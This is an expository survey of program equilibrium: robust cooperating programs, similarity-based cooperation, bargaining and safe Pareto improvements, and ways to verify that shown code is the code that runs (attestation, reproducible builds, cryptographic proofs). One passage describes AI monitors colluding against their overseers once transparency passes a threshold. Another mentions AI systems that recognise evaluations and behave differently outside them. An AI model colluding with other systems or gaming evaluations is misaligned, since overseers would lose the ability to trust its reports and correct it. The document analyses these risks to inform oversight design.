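In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that researchers want "robust" programs but usually don't define robustness formally, which one game theorist found strange. One concrete test is whether programs that work on different principles cooperate with one another. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, applies this test to four programs:

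- ε-grounded FairBot, with ε at most 2/3
- DupocBot, with no limit on the length of proofs
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates"
- PrudentBot, in a version that requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ

Any two of them cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four.

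The proof that DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other uses Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, whether at random or by copying DupocBot. So a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would guarantee that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and DupocBot finds it.

The condition on θ matters because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If ε = 0.01, a PrudentBot that requires a 99% chance of defection against DefectBot accepts FairBot, while one that requires certainty defects against it. Cooperating with a small probability to avoid endless simulation can therefore make a program fail a stricter program's test.

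### Seeing only how similar the programs are

All the programs described so far need the opponent's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that programs can cooperate when each receives only a single number measuring how differently the two make the present decision. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might have rougher evidence, such as knowing that they came from the same code base.

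In the simplest case, each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it receives is at most that threshold. The difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently for each program. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4. The program with threshold 1/2 cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time. The other cooperates 50% of the time.

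If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers theirs to 1 − x, with x at most 1/2. Player 1's program now cooperates only if x plus the noise is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. Player 2's program cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x. With the usual payoffs, player 1 gets

2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x,

so lowering the threshold doesn't pay. Lowering it further only makes things worse, and raising it doesn't help.

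Player 1's cooperation falls twice as fast as player 2's. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as it gives the other player at least twice what defecting adds to one's own payoff. Here it gives three times as much. The equilibria are then all pairs of equal thresholds above 0 and up to 1, and all pairs in which neither threshold is above 0, so that both players always defect. For example, if both thresholds are 0.4, both players cooperate 40% of the time and each gets 1.8.

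More noise doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation, because the players can raise their thresholds in proportion. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. If the noise follows a bell curve, no equilibrium is fully cooperative. If the ratio is also exactly 2 to 1, each program cooperates at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax value is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, so whoever provides the number does the comparison that CliqueBot does itself. More natural measures, which treat both players alike and give copies the lowest values, make fewer outcomes equilibria. Under one further condition, in symmetric games with additive payoffs, the best equilibria under these measures give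 both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could copy the other's program.

### Can neural networks learn this?

To test whether neural networks can find such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which each move is a mathematical function. A move counts as more cooperative the closer it is to one target function, and as more of a defection the closer it is to another. The networks therefore had to learn how to cooperate as well as when. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. Each network received a noisy measure of how much its outputs differed from the other's.

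The networks took turns training, each learning to maximize its payoff against the other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar programs raises a network's payoff only if the opponent does so too, so training doesn't favor it when the opponent hasn't learned it.

The researchers therefore first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. All 28 network pairs learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as it grew. After the networks in each pair had trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still partly cooperated. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by about 0.04 on average.

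The networks cooperated almost completely before they trained against each other, but less afterward. Random networks are also easy to tell from copies. A network that has only learned this distinction may cooperate with a trained opponent that resembles it but defects.

### When a change of behaviour leaves no trace

Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally. In their model, each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. At one extreme, the list identifies the opponent with certainty, and at the other, it is the same for every opponent and the program game reduces to the base game.

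Some information about an opponent can be useless for cooperation. If each program learns only which company wrote its opponent, a company can replace a cooperating program with a defecting one without the opponent noticing. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program, input and move, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but makes that move on that input. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs have the same outcomes as the corresponding equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect.

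The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program equilibrium led to moves that weren't an equilibrium of the base game. Then one player could gain by changing their move while the other player's move stayed the same. That player could submit a program that makes the better move but that the opponent's program can't distinguish from the original. The opponent's program would receive the same information and respond as before, so the player would gain, which means the original programs weren't an equilibrium.

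Testing has the same problem. If a player sees only how the opponent's program behaves on certain test inputs, the opponent can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without the player noticing. Tests can discourage this only if the program can't distinguish them from the actual game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is a concern with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

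### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much information the eight programs from their earlier analysis need to cooperate. They adapted each program to uncertainty by giving it a *caution* level. At caution 0.8, a program cooperates if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. Even the adapted DupocBot can be exploited, because a defector may look like a cooperator.

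The programs received one of two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals treated two programs as similar if they made the same moves against most of the eight programs. Textual signals measured similarity by counting the changes needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. Both kinds put most of the probability on programs similar to the actual opponent.

*Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs correspond to three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal provides 1.44 bits. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, to the nearest 0.01 tested:

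| Caution | Behavioural signals | Textual signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

When signals are behavioural and caution is 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At transparency 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it under replicator dynamics. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the thresholds, but no simulated population ends there.

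Textual signals require less transparency than the other kind at low caution and more at high caution, so neither kind is always better. At caution 1, the threshold is 1 because below full transparency the signals always leave some probability that the opponent is any given program, including DefectBot. A program that requires certainty therefore never gets it.

The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the proof budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also occurs in separate ranges of low transparency. Even under the original assumption, populations with behavioural signals cycle in three narrow ranges below the thresholds and cooperate mutually about 20% of the time. All these numbers come from a library of only eight programs, so they aren't estimates of how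 much real software would need to reveal.

Duclaux and colleagues suggest that this cooperation may be unwelcome. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on them to criticise or monitor one another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion against their overseers. The overseers would then want to keep transparency below the threshold. This could be difficult if the systems aren't cautious. At caution 0.5, about a fifth of a bit of information from textual signals is enough for the eight programs to cooperate fully.

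## Bargaining over which program to share

By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, matching programs can sustain any feasible agreement that gives each player at least their minimax value. Usually many agreements qualify, each written as a different program, and the players may prefer different ones.

### Two agreements and a breakdown

Suppose two companies can run a joint project in two ways. Plan A pays 4 to company 1 and 2 to company 2, and plan B pays 2 to company 1 and 4 to company 2. Without a plan, each company gets 1, which is also its minimax value. Program A carries out plan A against a copy of itself and punishes any other program. Program B does the same for plan B.

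| | Company 2 submits text A | Company 2 submits text B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 submits text A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Company 1 submits text B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both matching pairs are program equilibria, and each company prefers either pair to a breakdown. But if each submits the text it likes best, the texts don't match and both get 1.

In another equilibrium, each company chooses at random, submitting its favourite text three quarters of the time. The texts match only 3/8 of the time, and each company gets 1.75 on average, less than the 2 it would get from the plan it likes least.

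When two CliqueBots differ only by a stray space, neither player cares which version they use, so a short conversation solves the problem. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (*A commitment folk theorem*, 2010) compare the choice of program to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect talking to be enough, as it usually is for real buyers and sellers. Talking is less reliable when the parties want different contracts. To make the other give in, each may claim to expect its own favourite outcome, whatever it really believes (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, 2026).

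More flexible programs can fail in the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing to either. An accommodating program might accept the other user's favourite slot if the other program always demands it, and otherwise demand its own user's favourite. A user who expects to face such a program does best by submitting one that always demands their own favourite slot. If both users do this, their programs demand different slots and no meeting takes place.

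### A lottery that neither player can bias

The companies could toss a coin to choose between the plans, which would give each company 3 on average. But if each program tossed its own coin, the results would differ half the time. The programs need to use the same toss, and neither company should be able to control the result.

Kalai and colleagues use a *jointly controlled lottery* for this. In Fortnow's version, each player writes a random string into the program before submitting it, and the programs combine the two strings by *exclusive-or* (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. With one bit each, the program could look like this:

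```
r = 0    (or 1: the player tosses a coin before submitting)
if opponent's text = MY PROGRAM, ignoring the value of r in both:
    let s be the opponent's value of r
    if r XOR s = 0: carry out plan A
    otherwise: carry out plan B
otherwise: punish
```

Both programs read the same two bits, so they choose the same plan. The result is 0 when the bits match. If company 2 tosses a fair coin for its bit, they match half the time, whichever bit company 1 picks. Company 1 can't change the odds, so it loses nothing by tossing a fair coin too.

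Company 1 would gain from a program that read company 2's bit and then set its own bit to match. But such a program needs an extra instruction, so company 2's program would punish it. Each program now checks that the other matches a template with one blank, which holds a single 0 or 1. It can't require identical text, because two honest programs can differ in that bit. If the blank could hold any text, a company could hide instructions in it.

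With longer strings of n bits, the programs can give each outcome any probability that is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ. Kalai and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 instead of bits. Each player submits a description of the lottery, a random number and a fallback move. If the descriptions match, the lottery uses the fractional part of the two numbers' sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As with XOR, the result is uniformly random if either number is. If the descriptions differ, both players make their fallback moves.

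Such lotteries can achieve more than programs that randomise independently. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. With independent randomisation, the best equal payoff is 3.125 on average, when each fights with probability 5/8. A joint lottery that picks one player at random to fight gives each an average of 5. The loser would rather fight and get 2, but can't change the program after submitting it, and a program written to fight after losing wouldn't fit the template.

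The players must choose their strings without seeing each other's. If company 2 saw company 1's bit first, it could pick the plan. For players who can't submit simultaneously, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each publish a large number, the product of either two or three primes. The contract then depends on whether the two products have the same number of prime factors. Other people can't feasibly find a product's factors, but the player who chose them can reveal them later.

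The companies still have to agree on the odds. Company 1 would prefer a template that picks plan A three quarters of the time, which would give it an average of 3.5 and company 2 only 2.5. They may not accept an equal lottery either. If each is 80% sure the other will give in, each expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 from insisting on its favourite plan, which is more than the 3 it expects from the equal lottery. Both then insist and get 1 each.

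### Improving on whatever would have happened

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off as under their original program, whatever that would have led to, and in some cases makes someone better off. The players therefore don't need to agree on what would happen without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes how this makes it possible to recommend one game over another without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

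Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021, in a model where each player delegates to a representative and tells it which payoffs to pursue. By default, these are the player's true payoffs, but the players can agree to assign different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

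Suppose the territory is worth 10, each party loses 3 if they go to war, and party 1 would win 60% of the time. War then gives the parties 3 and 1 on average, while the lottery gives 6 and 4. However, delegates who know that a breakdown has become less harmful might make bolder demands. The parties can prevent this by assigning the delegates payoffs that make the lottery look as bad as war, so that they bargain exactly as before.

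The model assumes that players never choose strictly dominated moves, and that removing these moves doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs, so that each of a player's payoffs v becomes mv + b for some positive m. Neither assumption requires the representatives to have similar code, but each player has to verify that the other's representative pursues the assigned payoffs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider this hard, especially when people make the decisions themselves.

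They therefore study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. The simplest is *disarmament*, a promise not to make certain moves. Another is a promise to play a *token game*. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, so neither country would normally do it. But if both did, one by navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, a higher total than in any outcome they would otherwise reach.

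In the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have promised in advance to use a public lottery to turn each result into real moves. For example, if only country 1 writes "navy", the lottery selects the outcome worth (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and the one worth (−1, 8) with probability 1/3. On average, country 1 gets 5 and country 2 gets 2.

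| Choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only country 2 sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so each country has the same incentives when choosing a word as it had when choosing the real move. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last case, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can reach by choosing between the outcomes worth 2 and −10 with equal probability.) If they play the token game as they would have played the original, neither can lose from the change. Courts or concern for reputation can enforce the promises, and nobody has to read any code.

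But token games don't help with the joint project. Both plans are *efficient*, meaning no outcome is better for one company without being worse for the other. A token game must therefore leave company 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 unchanged. A formula mv + b that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves all numbers unchanged, so company 1's payoff from a breakdown stays at 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same holds in any two-player game where two of the default payoff pairs are efficient.

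Their 2026 paper adds promises to destroy some of one's own payoff, to pay the other player, or to trade with an outsider. Side payments can make improvements possible even in games without dominated moves, but for the joint project only trading with an outsider helps. The companies first sell an outsider a security that pays 4 if they name different plans. If they name different plans, they carry out plan A anyway, which yields 6 in total, pay the security's holder 4, and keep 1 each. Their incentives are therefore unchanged, and each also receives a share of the sale price.

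In the equilibrium where the companies choose at random, they name different plans 5/8 of the time, so the security is worth 2.5. If a buyer pays this much and the companies split it, each company's average payoff rises from 1.75 to 3. The companies must not see the price until they have named their plans. They also must not commit to plans before the sale, since they could then raise the price by making a breakdown more likely. The method assumes that the companies can transfer payoffs like money.

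### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that read each other's code can improve on a breakdown directly. DiGiovanni and colleagues give each program a *default program* and a *renegotiation rule*, which replaces some outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. The program then takes these steps:

1. Check whether the opponent's text also has this structure. If not, run the default program against it.
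2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both renegotiation rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, play it.
4. If they don't, make the default program's move.

For the joint project, the companies could keep texts A and B as their defaults and have both rules replace a breakdown with the equal lottery. Each would then get 3 instead of 1, even though their defaults call for different plans.

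Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a company's position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, provided each player is certain that opponents who don't end up renegotiating with them will respond to their program as they would to its default. The result requires players to maximise their expected payoff given what they believe, but not to predict each other correctly.

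But renegotiation may change which defaults the players choose. If a clash leads to the equal lottery, company 1 gets 4 or 3 by demanding plan A and 3 or 2 by demanding plan B, so it always demands plan A. Likewise, company 2 always demands plan B. A company whose rival would otherwise have given in now gets 3 instead of 4. Token games avoid this problem because they don't change the players' incentives.

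The methods differ in how much the players' code must have in common:

| Method | What must match or be verifiable | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | the whole text | nothing |
| **XOR lottery** | the template, including the odds | the random string |
| **Renegotiation** | the renegotiation structure and the chosen improvement | the default program |
| **Delegation** | the payoffs each representative pursues | all the code |
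| **Token game** | the promised moves, checked afterwards | all the code |

### Has the bargaining only moved?

Renegotiation rules can conflict just as programs can. If company 1's rule replaces a breakdown with plan A and company 2's replaces it with plan B, both companies still get 1. So one could object that reading code only moves the bargaining from the choice of plan to the choice of program, and then to the choice of improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this difficulty and called it the *SPI selection problem*.

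DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that part of the problem returns, but argue that players can limit the damage without agreeing on a particular improvement. In their revised method, each program specifies a set of acceptable improvements, which may depend on the opponent's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs follow their defaults.

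The efficient outcomes of the joint project are plan A, plan B and lotteries between them, so the least a company gets from any of them is 2. Company 1 can safely accept every outcome that gives company 2 exactly 2 and itself between 2 and 4. None of these gives company 2 more than plan A does, so company 2 has no new reason to hold out against plan A. Company 2 can likewise accept every outcome that gives company 1 exactly 2 and itself between 2 and 4. The only outcome in both sets is (2, 2), which the companies can reach by tossing a coin to choose between a breakdown and an equal lottery over the two plans.

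Under some assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always weakly prefer programs that accept such outcomes, so each player gets at least their lowest efficient payoff. The main assumption is that opponents don't withdraw other outcomes in response to the added ones. The sets also have to depend on the opponent's program. Otherwise, adding (2, 2) might lead the selection rule to choose it over an outcome like (3, 1.8), which company 1 prefers.

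Players also need to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to bargain over which one, because they can reach any outcome under any rule by changing their sets. They still need some coordination to settle on a rule before they submit their programs, as they would to settle on a programming language.

This guarantee reduces the loss from disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. A company that fails to agree on the equal lottery now loses 1 instead of 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may get no more than the guaranteed payoffs, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

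Having more ways to improve an outcome can make it harder for players to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 moves. Side payments made improvements from token games much more common and larger. But they also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to choose, because payments let players shift gains from one to the other. Improvements through delegation tended to be easier to agree on.

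### When code reveals what a player knows

So far, we have assumed that each company knows what the plans are worth to the other. But a player's payoffs are often private, and showing the code may reveal them. If a seller's program accepts any price of at least 60, a buyer's program can find that number in the code and offer exactly 60, even if the buyer would have paid 100.

Keeping such information secret can also lead to war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2, but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each country's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. A strong country 2 then rejects any share below 0.7, while a weak one accepts 0.1. If country 1 is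 90% sure that country 2 is weak, it gets 0.82 on average by offering 0.1, and only 0.3 by offering 0.7. So it offers 0.1, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

A strong country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, country 2 can instead commit to *conditional disclosure*, admitting the inspectors only if country 1's commitment guarantees an acceptable division and no attack. Players in the model may disclose nothing, but anything they do disclose must be true.

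In the general construction, players disclose their information only to those who have made the expected commitments, and punish anyone else without disclosing anything to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, can be reached in equilibrium if they give each player at least a certain minimum, based on what that player knows. This minimum is the lowest payoff the other players could force on that player while keeping their own information secret.

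Without disclosure, fewer outcomes are possible. Françoise Forges proves in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) that the payoffs must then also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by pretending to have different information. In some bargaining problems between a buyer and a seller, no efficient outcome meets this condition.

The commitments in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem recognise only the exact commitments they expect. The paper therefore also gives a program that extends ε-grounded FairBot. It simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose their information and keep to the agreement. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without completing this check. The programs share random numbers so that they stop simulating together. The programs' texts don't have to match, but a player can gain by deviating, by at most about 2% of the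 largest payoff in the game when ε = 0.01.

An opponent who can read the whole program may learn private information before the program decides whether to disclose it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more general objections that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different players' commitments may be incompatible.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately, so that players can show the code for their strategy without revealing that information. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can report only the agents' moves and the information they agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

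## Knowing that the code shown is the code that runs

In Howard's tournament, the same computer shows each program to its opponent and runs it, so CliqueBot reads the code that its opponent actually runs. Companies usually run their agents on their own machines, so one could show CliqueBot's source code but run DefectBot, which would score 4 against an opponent that really runs CliqueBot. As when servers compare fingerprints of texts, a company gains by cheating unless the other side's checks catch it at least a third of the time.

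An agent must check three links. The source code must correspond to the compiled file, which contains the instructions a processor executes. That file must be what is running on the opponent's machine. And the running program must control the move, so that nobody can change its C to a D afterwards.

### From source code to compiled file

Compiled files are hard for people to read. A *reproducible build* lets anyone check one without reading it:

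1. The developer publishes the source code, the compiled file and the exact tools and settings.
2. Other people compile the source with the same tools and settings.
3. They compare their file with the published one, bit by bit.

If the files match, the published file is what those tools produce from that source. A user who doesn't repeat the build has to trust somebody who did.

Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for trivial reasons. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as timestamps and folder names that end up in the file. Developers can remove most of them with patient work. In 2025, van Baal-Ilić announced that over 95% of the next release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was reproducible on standard PC processors. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian now blocks new packages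 that nobody can reproduce, though Gevers later said there would be exceptions.

For a language model, the counterpart of source code is the training data and the training program. Repeating the training on different hardware normally gives different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because the hardware rounds differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training gives bit-for-bit identical results on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors, so anyone can rerun a training step and compare the result. Making the results identical made the main matrix multiplications several times slower.

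### When the compiler is suspect

In 1984, Ken Thompson warned that a subverted compiler can add hidden behaviour to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, while all the source code looks clean. A reproducible build doesn't reveal this, since everyone who uses that compiler gets the same subverted file.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a check that Henry Spencer proposed in 1998. It needs the suspect compiler's source code S, its compiled file A, and a second compiler T:

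1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is A again.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S with B.
4. Compare this last result with A, bit by bit.

B usually differs from A because T and A translate code differently. But if A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B should behave alike and turn S into the same file. Step 1 shows that A turns S into A, so B should also turn S into A. If A contains hidden behaviour that T doesn't pass on to B, the files in step 4 differ, so comparing them can reveal the problem without an analysis of how A behaves.

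T can be slow, and can even be malicious as long as that doesn't affect the result. Each compiler must always give the same output for the same input. Somebody still has to read S, because a match only shows that A does what S describes.

### From compiled file to running process

A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Remote attestation* lets a distant party find out which program is inside:

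1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its initial code and data, known as the *measurement*.
2. The other party sends a fresh random number, so that an old report won't pass as a new one.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

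*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that when a language model runs on a GPU, the other party needs one report on the software and another on the GPU. A CliqueBot could request its own measurement from its hardware and compare it with the opponent's.

Attestation adds little delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured 1.16 seconds to attest a processor and GPU together. In Fortnow's model, at a billion steps per second, this delay would reduce a payoff of 3 by less than 0.004. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

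The other party has to trust the manufacturer and its firmware. According to the same survey, newer server hardware has given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so the other party must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine. This is tolerable if a neutral cloud company owns the machine, but not if an opponent does, because the check is meant to guard against the opponent.

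A measurement is also of little use to someone who can't connect it to source code. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 applications that use trusted execution environments. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference measurement, and the team could reproduce the measurement for ten, three of them with unpublished details from the developers. For one Microsoft framework, the missing detail was the name of the folder where the developers had compiled it. Two other applications create a new security certificate during every build and include it in the measurement, so no two builds have the same measurement.

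### From running process to move

Suppose an attested agent outputs C, which means "pay". Its owner could ignore the output and keep the money. To prevent this, the protected program can hold the only copy of the key that authorises the payment. The opponent then has to check that the program never gives the key to anyone.

A *smart contract* is another way to ensure that the code shown is the code that runs. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. These computers all run the contract and agree on the result. Anyone can read the contract's compiled code, and because the contract can hold money, running that code can make the payment directly. On Ethereum, a contract can look up the hash of another contract's code, which is all that a CliqueBot needs. However, some contracts leave their decisions to a second contract that the owner can replace, so two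 contracts with identical code can act differently.

Having every computer on a blockchain run a large language model would be far too expensive. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) instead proposes running the model once on attested hardware and accepting the result provisionally. Others can then challenge it, and the system requires cryptographic proofs for a random sample of results. In simulations, this added $0.07 per query.

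### Proving that a model produced an output

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how they work:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match with other weights.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate result.
3. It expresses the computation as equations and constructs a short proof that the recorded values satisfy them.
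4. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without seeing the weights.

Constructing the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues report that it took almost 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters processing 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer systems are much faster. With *Sable* (2026), a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for about 4,000 tokens or 28 cents for about 16,000. This is still too slow for ordinary conversation, but the price is small for a contract worth thousands of dollars.

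Providers can save work by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and commit to the values that pass between them. They always prove the first and last chunks, plus three picked at random. Proving took 21 minutes, and checking took 46 seconds. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the probability of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising that to the one third that deters a fake CliqueBot would require picking 54 chunks at random.

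The random sample must be chosen after the commitment is made, just as the random prime must be chosen after the programs are fixed when servers compare texts. Otherwise a cheater can try new commitments until the sample misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Lim and Yong also stress that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". Their proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. In their tests, this version's most likely next token matched the original's only 85% of the time.

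If the model picks its words at random, even a complete proof leaves a loophole, because the owner can run the model repeatedly until it defects and then prove that run. The players can prevent this by choosing the random numbers jointly, as in the XOR lottery. They also need something to hold back the moves until the proofs arrive, such as a smart contract that holds both players' deposits.

| Method | What it shows | What one must trust |
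|---|---|---|
| **Reproducible build** | this source gives this file | the compiler, and whoever repeated the build |
| **Diverse double-compiling** | the compiler's file matches its source | that the second compiler doesn't contain the same attack |
| **Remote attestation** | this file was loaded on genuine hardware | the manufacturer, and anyone with physical access |
| **Smart contract** | this public code decides the payment | the computers that maintain the blockchain |
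| **Cryptographic proof** | these weights gave this output for this input | the cryptography and the proof software |

### What counts as the same agent

Two agents can run the same language model and still behave differently. All of these affect what such an agent does:

| Component | How two "identical" agents might differ |
|---|---|
| **Weights** | one company uses a compressed or retrained version |
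| **Prompt** | one owner adds "never pay first" |
| **Tools** | only one agent can look up the other's past deals |
| **Memory** | one agent has notes from an earlier dispute |
| **Sampling settings** | one agent picks its words more randomly |
| **Inputs** | one agent learns that it is the buyer, the other that it is the seller |

Matching weight hashes establish much less than CliqueBot's comparison of whole programs, since an agent told to cooperate and one told to defect can share every weight. For an equivalent check, the players would have to compare everything in the table, or start two fresh copies with empty memories and a prompt that describes both roles in the same way.

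Exact copies can still make different moves if they sample at random. If the model cooperates with probability 0.9, two copies that draw their random numbers independently make different moves 18% of the time, and each gets 2.80 on average. Giving both copies the same random numbers solves this in principle, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't remove differences that arise in the arithmetic.

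### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at *temperature* 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

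The differences come from rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and their software picks the fastest order for the size of the batch, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. If the two tokens are "cooperate" and "defect", two exact copies can make different moves.

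The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The slowdown can be larger. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that such methods reduce the work a server can handle by up to 74%. Their own system processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch to the same size, so the fast standard software always uses the same order. It handles 15% to 324% more work than the earlier remedy.

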